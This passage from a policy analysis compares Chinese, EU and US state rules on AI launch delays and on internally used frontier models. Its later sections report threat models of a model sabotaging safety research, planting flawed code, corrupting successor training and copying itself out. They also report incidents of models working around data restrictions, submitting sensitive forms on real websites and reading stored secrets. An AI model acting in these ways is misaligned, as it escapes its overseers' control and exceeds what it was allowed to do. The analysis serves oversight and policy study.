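|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission | Day 14 | None |
| EU | Confirm its safety framework | Day 42 | None |
| EU | Finish the full assessment and give the AI Office the Model Report | Day 190 (for the report, about day 211 under certain conditions) | None in law |
| New York | Have a current disclosure statement | Before it develops the model in the state | None |
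| California, New York, Illinois | Publish the transparency report | Day 190 | None |
| US government (voluntary) | Give officials up to 30 days with the model before outside partners get it | From day 160, if no outsider gets the model before launch | None if it starts by day 160 |
| China | Obtain a filing number | Before the chatbot opens; about day 190 to day 280 if filing starts on day 100 | 0 to 90 days |

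The company has to test the model for Europe and the American states, but it can do that during the 90 days it had already set aside. Only the Chinese rule is likely to delay the launch on its own. The figures for China are based on an assumed filing time of three to six months, starting when officials have a working model to try.

The added wait is the length of the review minus the time the company would have spent before launch anyway, or zero if the review is shorter. It therefore depends as much on how quickly the company usually launches as on how quickly the regulator works. Ninety days between internal use and launch is fairly long. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to outside partners after six weeks. If the hypothetical company launched that quickly, on day 142, the same Chinese review would add between 48 and 138 days.

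### How long does Chinese filing take?

The Cyberspace Administration of China does not promise a decision by any date. Guangzhou's official guide to its procedures sets no time limit for either the provincial or the national review. Most published estimates of how long filing takes come from firms that sell help with it. Sabio writes in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a full filing can take several months, particularly if officials ask for changes and test again. The three to six months in the example come from *CAC Filing System*, a guide by the American consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* covers only the older and easier algorithm filing.

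| Step | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Informal consultation before submission | 1 to 3 months | Tech Jacks Solutions |
| Algorithm filing | Up to 40 working days | AppInChina |
| Algorithm filing | 2 to more than 5 months | Tech Jacks Solutions |
| Large-model filing | 3 to 6 months | Tech Jacks Solutions |
| Registration of an application built on a filed model | 2 to 3 months | Tech Jacks Solutions |

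These numbers are rough. The two estimates for the algorithm filing barely overlap, and neither firm says how many cases it counted. A firm that sells help with the process has some reason to make it look slow, but also a reason to promise clients a quick result.

The firms may also be measuring the wait from different starting points. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a practice guide from late 2025 that explains the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules to providers, describes the procedure in Beijing. A company first phones the city's office, fills in a form about its model and joins a queue. Officials then test the model in person, and the company receives the filing form only after that test. A company that counts from the phone call will report a much longer wait than one that counts from the day it submitted its papers.

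If the hypothetical company waits until day 100 to begin the informal consultation, and both estimates from Tech Jacks are right, it will receive its filing number between day 220 and day 370. If it consults the provincial office while the model is still training, the consultation need not delay the launch. The algorithm filing need not delay it either. Doing the two filings one after the other could add eight weeks or more, but Sabio advises companies to prepare them in parallel.

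The practice guide also allows about five months for preparation: one for sorting data, two for training the model, and two for adjusting it and testing it internally. A company has to train and test its model whether or not it files, so these five months should not all be counted as delay on top of the regulator's three to six. Filing adds a smaller amount of work, such as writing the sets of questions that the model should refuse.

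Applicants cause some of the delay themselves. According to Sabio, a common cause is that the product doesn't match the paperwork. For instance, a filter described in the safety assessment may be missing from the version officials try. Companies also can't avoid the wait by calling a launch a "public beta". The practice guide lists this among providers' common mistakes, since the rules don't exempt tests that are open to anyone.

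### Ernie Bot, 2023

The best-known early wait was for Ernie Bot, the chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023 and let business customers and people with invitation codes try it. The company opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later.

The filing procedure did not exist for most of those 168 days, so the figure does not measure how long a filing took. The regulator published its draft rules on 11 April, nearly four weeks after the presentation, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. Ernie Bot opened 16 days later, on the same day as chatbots from several other Chinese developers, including Baichuan and Zhipu. These developers are unlikely to have all finished their products at once, so the regulator's schedule probably determined the date.

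Even so, we can't attribute all 168 days to the regulator. Baidu released a better version of the underlying model in June, and it might not have wanted to open the March version to hundreds of millions of people anyway. It also needed enough chips to serve them. But the case does show that a government can delay a launch because it hasn't decided on its rules yet, and this kind of delay should shrink once the rules exist.

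### Apple Intelligence, 2024 to 2026

Apple waited much longer, at a time when the procedure was well established. Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for the company's phones and computers, such as tools for rewriting text and editing photos.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Apple releases the first features in the United States and other countries |
| February 2025 | Apple and Alibaba announce a partnership for China |
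| By June 2025 | Their applications are with the regulator, but have stalled |
| July 2026 | The regulator lists Apple Intelligence among newly filed services |
| 29 September 2026 | Apple renews a telecoms licence for its new iPhone, which now lists the filed models |
| 4 November 2026 | A trial version reaches Chinese users |
| December 2026 | Planned official launch |

The total delay is about two years. Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* attributes it to China's strict regulation and to the lack of access there to the Google and OpenAI models that Apple uses elsewhere. Without those models, Apple had to find a Chinese partner and build a different product. The first few months, before the deal with Alibaba, are therefore little evidence of how fast officials work.

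The next part of the wait seems to have come during the regulator's review, but tension between China and the United States may have caused it. 9to5Mac quotes a Financial Times report that the two companies submitted several products for approval in 2025. By June of that year the applications had stalled, so the review took at least 13 months, more than twice the top of the consultancy's range. The Standard's *Apple and Alibabas AI rollout in China delayed by Trumps trade war* reports that people familiar with the matter blamed this tension for the delay. According to iDrop News' *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China*, one person told the Financial Times that reviews of all deals involving American companies had slowed.

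Other foreign companies' models passed while Apple was waiting. In November 2025 a voice assistant for Mercedes-Benz cars became the first model from a foreign company to pass in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The practice guide lists a Volvo assistant and a Tesla customer service bot in the same first group. Tesla is American, so American ownership alone didn't block a filing. But the comparison with Apple is limited, because a bot that answers questions about cars would worry a censor much less than writing tools on millions of phones.

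Apple also had to wait after completing the filing. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported the clearance on 15 July, but the trial began 16 weeks later. Apple needed a further clearance before it could offer the features to consumers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The industry ministry had to add the models to the phone's telecoms licence, a requirement separate from the filing rules for chatbots. It did so in late September, and the trial began five weeks later. Apple may have needed those weeks to finish the software. China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) puts the official launch in December, and ChinaTechNews reports that the launch will not include the AI version of Apple's assistant Siri.

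### Can companies avoid the wait?

A Chinese developer could launch abroad while it waits for its filing at home. Bit Wise raised this in 2024 only as a possibility, along with selling to businesses instead of the public. Developers may also launch abroad first to find customers who pay more, so a list of such launches wouldn't show how many happened because of the filing requirement.

The evidence that companies released open weights first is stronger. Zhipu published the weights of ChatGLM-6B in March 2023, more than five months before it opened its chatbot to the Chinese public. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-7B in early August 2023 and opened its own chatbot in mid-September. These dates are consistent with a developer being able to publish weights before it has any filing. They don't prove that filing was the motive, because open weights also attract programmers and publicity.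 In both cases the published model was smaller than the one behind the company's main service.

Relying on an old filing may be the most important way to avoid the wait. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) gives the three filing numbers listed on the telecoms licence for Apple's new phone, but doesn't explain their digits. The number for Alibaba's Qwen ends in 20230901, which looks like a date in September 2023, the month Alibaba opened its chatbot to the public. If it is a date, a phone licensed in autumn 2026 relies on a filing from 2023, although Alibaba has replaced the underlying model many times since.

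Officials may have looked at each new version without changing the number. But the regulator's public notices record hardly any changed filings, so a company can probably often upgrade the model in a filed service without repeating the whole procedure. The three-to-six-month wait would then mainly affect new services and new companies. In the worked example, a company that already had a filed chatbot in China might launch there on day 190 after all, while a newcomer with an identical model would wait until the following season.

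### Late launches in the EU

In recent years, several AI products reached the EU late or not at all. People often blame "EU regulation" in general, but it matters which law is responsible, because privacy and competition rules would delay products even without the AI Act.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Gap | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 16 weeks | Privacy |
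| Meta's assistant Meta AI | 18 April 2024 (wider launch) | 20 March 2025 | 48 weeks | Privacy |
| Image-reading versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | Withheld | | Privacy, according to press reports |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 22 weeks | Competition |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 12 weeks | None stated |

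Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information about privacy. In June 2024, the same regulator asked Meta to stop its plans to train models on European users' public posts, and Meta said it couldn't launch its assistant in Europe for the time being. When Meta announced a month later that it would withhold its next image-reading models, it blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that the underlying problem was privacy law and its effect on training data, not the AI Act.

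Apple attributed the delay to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes a few very large companies open their products to rivals. It feared the law would force it to weaken the security of its devices. But the software update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Apple might have waited for those languages anyway, so the law may account for less than the full 22-week delay.

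None of these products waited for an assessment under the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, after every date in the table. Companies could have been worried about the Act before then, and Meta's phrase is vague enough to include that. Any resulting delay would have come from uncertainty about a law, much like Baidu's wait for rules that did not yet exist.

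Where a launch is delayed can help identify the cause. OpenAI held Sora back from Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU. The AI Act doesn't apply in either country, but both have privacy laws similar to the EU's. A delay caused by the AI Act should affect only the EU, with the product launching in Britain and Switzerland on the same day as in the United States. A delay caused by the Digital Markets Act would follow the same pattern, but that law binds only a short list of companies. The clearest sign of a delay caused by the AI Act would therefore be a late launch in the EU alone by a developer that isn't on the list. Of the five cases, Apple's comes closest to this pattern, but Apple is on the list.

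The Act could still slow future launches. Enforcement is only four months old, and companies under formal questioning may become more careful. The timetable itself is unlikely to cause long delays, because the company doesn't have to wait for an answer from the AI Office. Any delay would come from running tests that the company would not otherwise have run, or from having people write the report instead of finishing the product. A developer that publishes long system cards in the United States already does much of that work.

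### What happens when the launch date comes first?

Checks before launch can delay a release, but companies can also shorten the checks to keep a launch date. Suppose a company has promised a product for day 190 and planned 90 days of testing, but training overruns by 30 days. It can move the launch to day 220 and keep the full 90 days of testing, or keep the date and test for 60 days. A rule that requires publication at release allows either choice, as does the EU Code, which sets a standard for the tests but no minimum time for them.

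Under the Chinese procedure, a development overrun delays the launch unless the schedule allowed more time than the review needs. Officials can't begin testing until they have a working model, and the company can't shorten their review. People seldom argue for approval on the grounds that, even if officials find nothing, it stops the company from cutting testing to make up for delays. However, the company may rush its own tests to join the queue sooner.

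Some evidence suggests that companies shorten their tests. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing people at the company, that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the celebration before it knew the results. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied that it had cut corners.

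The Financial Times reported a similar change in April 2025. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week. Outside testers' complaints to Axios in 2026 suggest that the trend has continued and isn't confined to one company's staff.

These reports rely on a small number of mostly anonymous people, and testers nearly always want more time. Calendar time is also an imperfect measure of effort. OpenAI responded in 2025 that it had automated many of its tests, and a hundred automated tests in three days could reveal more than a few people testing by hand for a month. This argument is reasonable for tests of skill, where a computer can set the task and mark the answer.

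The argument is much less convincing for tests that need people or time. More computing power would not have sped up the biologists in Anthropic's three-day trial. The company's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is more direct evidence of the harm a short limit can do, because the deadline led the team to focus on blatant failures. That deadline was for internal use, but one for a public launch should affect the team's choices in the same way.

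No law caused these short tests. OpenAI had no legal duty to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, and competition with Google and others is enough to explain the hurry. Requiring publication at release risks leaving this pressure in place. It may even add a little, since a company with a fixed launch date must also finish a public document by then. But publication also lets outsiders compare companies' tests, and a company that had to report a one-week test might choose to run a longer one.

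### What the figures can show about overall pace

The number of Chinese filings has risen quickly. According to the practice guide, 73 services completed a filing in September and October 2025. In the same two months of 2026, 133 did. These counts don't measure how long each service waited, so we can't conclude from them that filing has become faster.

If a queue is neither growing nor shrinking, the average wait equals the number of applications in it divided by the number that leave each month. About 66 services a month left the Chinese queue in autumn 2026. If 300 applications were pending, the average wait was about four and a half months, and if 100 were pending, it was about one and a half months. The regulator doesn't publish the number pending, so outsiders can't calculate the wait. If it included that number in each of its notices, we would learn more about delay than we can from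 all of the advisers' estimates.

Officials have probably learned from reviewing more than a thousand services since 2023, and applicants can now read a national standard with pass marks. Both should make each review quicker. But advisers were still quoting several months in mid-2026, so officials may be using the time saved to handle more applicants. Local governments also offer subsidies for completing a filing. The practice guide lists dozens, including one of 1 million yuan in one of Beijing's development zones. Some of the growth in filings may therefore come from companies that wanted the money or the prestige and would not otherwise have hurried to open a service to the public.

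Newspaper coverage is biased toward long waits. Apple's wait became news because it was so long and Apple is so well known, while a dictionary app that got its number in ten weeks gets no coverage. The regulator's lists have the opposite bias because they omit companies that gave up, for example after a year of corrections, so averages exclude those waits.

The time a company waits for approval can be longer than the delay the approval causes, because the company can test, negotiate with customers and buy chips while it waits, and some of those things might have held up the release anyway. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei. An outsider who knew only that the model was late might have attributed the delay to Chinese censors. The same problem applies to the 13 days between the limited and general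 releases of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had planned about two weeks of further tests for that period.

A review before launch can delay each model without reducing the number released each year. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and each one then spends four months in review. If the staff can work on the next model in the meantime, customers still get three models a year, each four months late. Development inside the company would slow down only if the review took up the time of the people who build the models, or if the company needed the income from one model to pay for the next.

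Delays matter when the technology improves this fast. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, users who get every model four and a half months late have one that can handle tasks about half as long as the newest model can. With a delay of 13 days, the tasks are about 6% shorter. A delay also gives people who defend computer systems that much longer to prepare before attackers have the new model, provided that the developer lets the defenders use it first.

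On this evidence, the check in China may well delay a new service by some months, and a politically sensitive one can open more than a year late. There is no clear evidence so far that the EU's AI Act or the American state laws delay releases. That is expected of rules without a waiting period, but these are too new to draw firm conclusions. The available figures don't support a stronger claim in either direction about the overall pace of AI. Measuring that would require knowing when companies finished their models and when they had planned to launch them, and companies treat both dates as trade secrets.

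## Which rules reach a model used only inside the company?

A company can use a model internally while it waits for a Chinese filing number, or if it decides not to release the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. China's rules on generative AI do not apply to internal use. California's law already does, and New York's and Illinois's will from 2027, but these laws mostly require a company to describe its own precautions and report privately to officials. It is unclear whether EU rules cover internal use.

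### China

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore let thousands of its engineers use a model as a coding agent without filing anything with the CAC, however capable the model is. The older rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis do not cover this use either, because they also govern services offered over the internet.

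Some general laws still apply. A company that trains a model on personal information has to follow the data protection law whether or not it releases the model. Trial rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, come closest to a check on development itself. They require outside experts to repeat the ethics review of certain projects, including the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk. An unreleased frontier model might fall into either group, but the rules set no compute threshold and require no tests of what a model can do.

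### The EU: can a model enter the market without leaving the company?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Two provisions appear to exempt work done before then. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market entry from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by AGORA, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system enters the market or goes into service. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. On this reading, a company could use an unreleased frontier model for years without having any duties to the AI Office.

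Both exclusions end at market entry, however, so they do not help to decide when market entry happens. Kwon and Casper argue that it can happen inside the company, and they take the argument largely from Pistillo. It has three steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use" in the EU. An AI system here is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things.
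2. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
3. A model can't do much research or coding without access to files, code and computers, so a company that wants to use it seriously will build it into a system.

If this is right, a model enters the market on the day the company's staff in the EU start working with the system.

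However, under the next sentence of the same recital, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the duties "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Kwon and Casper do not discuss this exception, and Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote.

The exception applies only if both conditions hold. Under the European Commission's guidance, internal use therefore counts as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for a product or service, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Freshfields lists this among the Commission's examples of market entry, alongside access through an API or a download. Pistillo cites the same example to support a broad reading of "placing on the market" but omits the two conditions, which limit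 the example to some internal use.

The exception's reach depends mostly on the word "essential". A model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot seems essential to the chatbot, but the company could reply that last year's model would do the same job more slowly. The case that worries people most is a model that helps train its successor, and it is harder to settle. Customers can't buy the successor yet, so the model's work on it isn't essential to any product they now have, though it may be essential to the next one.

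Recital 97 then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the exception for internal processes never applies to frontier models. Alternatively, the "relevant" obligations could be only those that apply once a model is on the market, in which case the sentence changes nothing. The first reading seems better, since the sentence comes straight after the exception and gives the harm these models could do as a reason for treating them differently. This sentence is the recital's strongest support for Kwon and Casper's conclusion, but they don't use it.

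Even so, recitals are part of a law's preamble, and the EU's Court of Justice uses them to interpret articles but not to override them. Pistillo relies on this principle to limit recital 109, which would otherwise exempt anyone who uses a model for scientific research. A company could use the same principle against recital 97. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put *systems* into service, but for *models* it mentions only placing on the market. The company would argue that legislators left out "putting into service" on purpose.

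### Research, and use outside the EU

Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. A general-purpose model has many uses almost by definition, so a company would struggle to show that research was its only purpose. The preamble also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a company starts using the resulting system.

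The Act gives no test for distinguishing scientific research from product research. Pistillo borrows one from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process is product research. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people in order to study how deception arises would be scientific research, but using a model to improve the company's training methods would not.

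Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. A company automating its AI research would probably cite the data protection law, while the AI Office would probably cite the chemicals law.

The rules also depend on where a model is offered or used. Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 3 defines market entry as first making a model available on the Union market, and the "own use" in the argument above must also take place in the EU. An American developer could therefore avoid meeting either condition before launch by keeping its newest model away from its European offices. Pistillo points out that the Act also applies where people in the EU use the *output* of a system run elsewhere, for example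 if staff in Paris work with research results that an AI produced in California. But that rule covers systems, so it may not trigger the duties on systemic risk, which apply to models.

The table applies these rules to a company that has built an unreleased model into an internal system. No court has ruled on any of these cases.

| Internal use | Do the model duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Staff in Paris write code for the company's public chatbot with it | Probably, if the chatbot depends on it |
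| The Dublin office screens job applicants with it | Yes on the Commission's reading, because it affects their rights |
| Staff in Munich summarise meetings with it | Only if frontier models never qualify for the exception |
| Researchers in Paris build a small deceptive model purely to study it | No, this is scientific research |
| Staff in San Francisco, and nobody in the EU, train the next model with it | Probably not until something reaches the EU |

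### What the AI Office would learn

The notice to the Commission can arrive before any release, because the duty to notify depends on training compute. But the European Commission describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that never intends to offer a model there could argue that it has no duty to notify. If a company notifies the Commission and later decides not to offer the model, the AI Office will know that the model exists and roughly how much compute went into it, but not what it can do.

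Test results come with the Model Report, which the Code of Practice ties to market entry. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only internally, the AI Office mainly sees the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. This conflicts with their other argument, that building a model into an internal system places it on the market, because the Model Report would then be due at that point. For Mythos Preview, that would have been 24 February, when internal use began, instead of 7 April, when partners got the model, assuming that some of the first users were in the EU. So either the Model Report is due much earlier than a public launch, or the recital doesn't have the effect Kwon and Casper hope for.

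The Code was plainly written with internal use in mind. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and signatories have to assess risks throughout development. A signatory that plans a European launch therefore has to consider its internal use, however the dispute over recital 97 is resolved. The dispute matters most for a model that the company never plans to sell in Europe.

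### California, New York and Illinois

State legislators wrote internal use into their laws. AGORA's text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) says catastrophic risk can come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A large developer's public framework must describe how it assesses and manages such risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft.

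The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, take this to mean that the company must explain its precautions, and why it thinks they are adequate, before extensive use begins. But the wording only requires the company to publish a general account of its approach and follow it, not to publish anything about a particular model when staff start using it. A framework that promised a one-day review like Anthropic's would satisfy the text.

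The law also does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to how long the company uses the model, how much, how deeply it connects the model to other systems, or how far it relies on the results. These measures can give very different answers. Suppose 40 researchers run one model overnight as thousands of agents that rewrite training code, while 4,000 office workers use another to tidy up their emails. By headcount, only the second model is in extensive use, but the first is the one to worry about. A developer can define the word in its framework, where outsiders can at least read and criticise the definition, or leave it undefined.

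A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. The law doesn't require a summary before internal use starts.

Three months is a long time between reports when models advance this quickly. Mythos Preview spent 42 days in internal use before partners got it. If reports are due every 91 days and a model's internal phase starts at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a due date falls within 42 days is 42/91, or about 46%. In the other 54% of cases, the model would reach outsiders before the state was due to receive any summary covering its internal use. Pistillo cites METR's estimate that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the best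 public ones. An internal phase of that length would include a due date about two times in three.

According to the analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models. Legislators replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them.

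This makes it hard to find out how the summaries work in practice. The law took effect in January 2026, so a developer on the default schedule should have sent a summary around the start of April, July and October. The state's first yearly report on safety incidents is due by January 2027, but officials don't have to include how many summaries arrived or whether anyone followed up on them. For now, the public learns more from what companies disclose voluntarily, such as Anthropic's account of its 24-hour review, and from their participation in METR's study of internal models.

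New York's provisions are nearly identical, according to Kwon and Casper. Illinois follows the same pattern with some differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries due from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
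| Framework must cover internal use from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit of these duties | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly added that updates must be "agreed upon by the Agency". The wording leaves unclear whether the agency must agree to a developer's choice of schedule or only to later changes, but either would give officials more say than they have in California. The yearly audit is the more important difference, because it covers the section of the act that contains both the framework and the summaries. From 2028, an outside auditor will therefore check whether a company handles internal use as it promised.

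All of these duties on internal use apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. That limit makes some sense for rules about products but fits internal use badly, because a company that keeps its best model to itself may have little to sell. A well-funded laboratory with a frontier model, no customers and no large parent company would not have to produce a framework or a summary under the states' laws, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

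No federal duty fills the gap. The 30-day window in President Trump's June order is voluntary and comes before the first release to outside partners, so it does not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

### Three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill, and grouped the weaknesses under three headings.

The first is unclear scope. Their plainest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025. It would require every developer of an advanced system to take part in a government testing programme, and would ban the deployment of systems that had not complied. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer that kept its system in-house could ignore the programme without breaking the ban.

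The second gap is that companies assess models at fixed moments, while internal models keep changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it a little further each day on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to trigger a new assessment under the company's criteria. The EU Code's rule on material changes helps, but the company judges which changes are material. Changes to a public product are easier to spot because customers notice when it behaves differently.

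The third is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. New York will have a register of large developers, but it won't list the models they run internally. Officials in several jurisdictions can demand documents, but that power is of limited use when they don't know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see its monitoring data. With AI, officials depend heavily on the company's own summaries and on employees who speak up. California protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, but the legislature removed contractors from that protection before passing the bill.

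Kwon and Casper do not recommend one solution, but two of the options they discuss would replace "extensively" with a firmer test. The first would apply the law once a model does work the company relies on, gets access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. This is close to what people worry about, but regulators would have to take the company's word for it. The second would apply the law once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. An inspector could check that amount against the company's computing records, but an email assistant used by the whole staff might pass the limit long before a small team's research agent did.

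## What risks arise before release, and would the rules catch them?

An unreleased model can lead to harm in four main ways. Someone could steal it, or an insider could misuse it. It could act against its developer's intentions while it has access to the company's systems. It could also speed up the company's research so much that outsiders no longer know what AI can do.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

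A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the filters on the public product. The risk begins once training produces a model worth stealing, and it continues after launch unless the company publishes the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. The effort began about six weeks after staff started using Mythos Preview.

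Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company's systems in July. A human intruder with a similar model might gain as much access, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions stolen weights in its account of the summer's incidents.

The evidence shows that insiders had an opportunity to misuse models, but not that any did or wanted to. Anthropic let contractors exchange 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapons filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A contractor who wanted a weapon would therefore have met fewer obstacles than an ordinary customer.

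### Models with access to company systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model as "unlikely compared with internal usage", so the company expects more of this risk to come from its own use of the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, the blogger thezvi lists the eight pathways to harm that Anthropic considers. They include a model quietly undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting its successors' training data and copying itself out of the company.

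The behaviour observed so far has been much less dramatic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to some of its staff in the spring. They saw failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited access. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on protected data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal effects and briefed the White House.

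### Faster research out of sight

If models do much of the work of building better models, a company's unreleased systems could become far more capable than anything outsiders have tested. A small team from METR spent 11 weeks looking for such an effect at Anthropic, examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

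The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

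METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the models it had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk from automated research. METR agreed, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility when the review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. Anthropic had volunteered for the review, and without it the public might not have learned of the possibility at all.

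### How long do companies use models before release?

Companies rarely publish the day on which staff start using a model, so most of the periods below are minimums.

| Model | Inside the company by | Reached outside users | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April, selected partners only | 42 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | About 20 May | Still internal on 20 July | At least 2 months |
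| Anthropic's "Model 2" | 15 July | No release planned in August | Open-ended |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 23 September | 9 November | At least 47 days |

The date for the OpenAI model comes from OpenAI's remark on 20 July that it had announced the model's solution to a mathematical problem about two months earlier. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dates its observations of an early version to 23 September. This shows that the model existed by then, but not how many employees were using it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) does report that the model helped the company's engineers before release.

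The general public usually waits longer than selected partners. Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model Anthropic sold to the general public, came out 105 days after Mythos Preview entered internal use. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore six weeks from internal use to release to the first partners, and three and a half months to public release. METR's estimate of a two-month lead falls between the two. OpenAI had GPT-4 for longer, six months, before launching it in 2023, although no law then required a check before release.

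Models that companies never intend to release don't fit this estimate. In February, the model that Anthropic's staff used most was Opus 4.6, which was also available to customers. According to Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model, staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and other work as an agent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August they were also heavily using Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE describes similar uses, such as writing software, producing training data and automating other engineering tasks.

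It is hard to tell how far ahead Model 2 was. It led by only 1.5 points on a general index of ability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so differences of a few points on this test may mean little. Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

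The same report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". It came out on 14 August but covered the period up to 15 July, so even a company that reports voluntarily and at length described its internal models with a month's delay.

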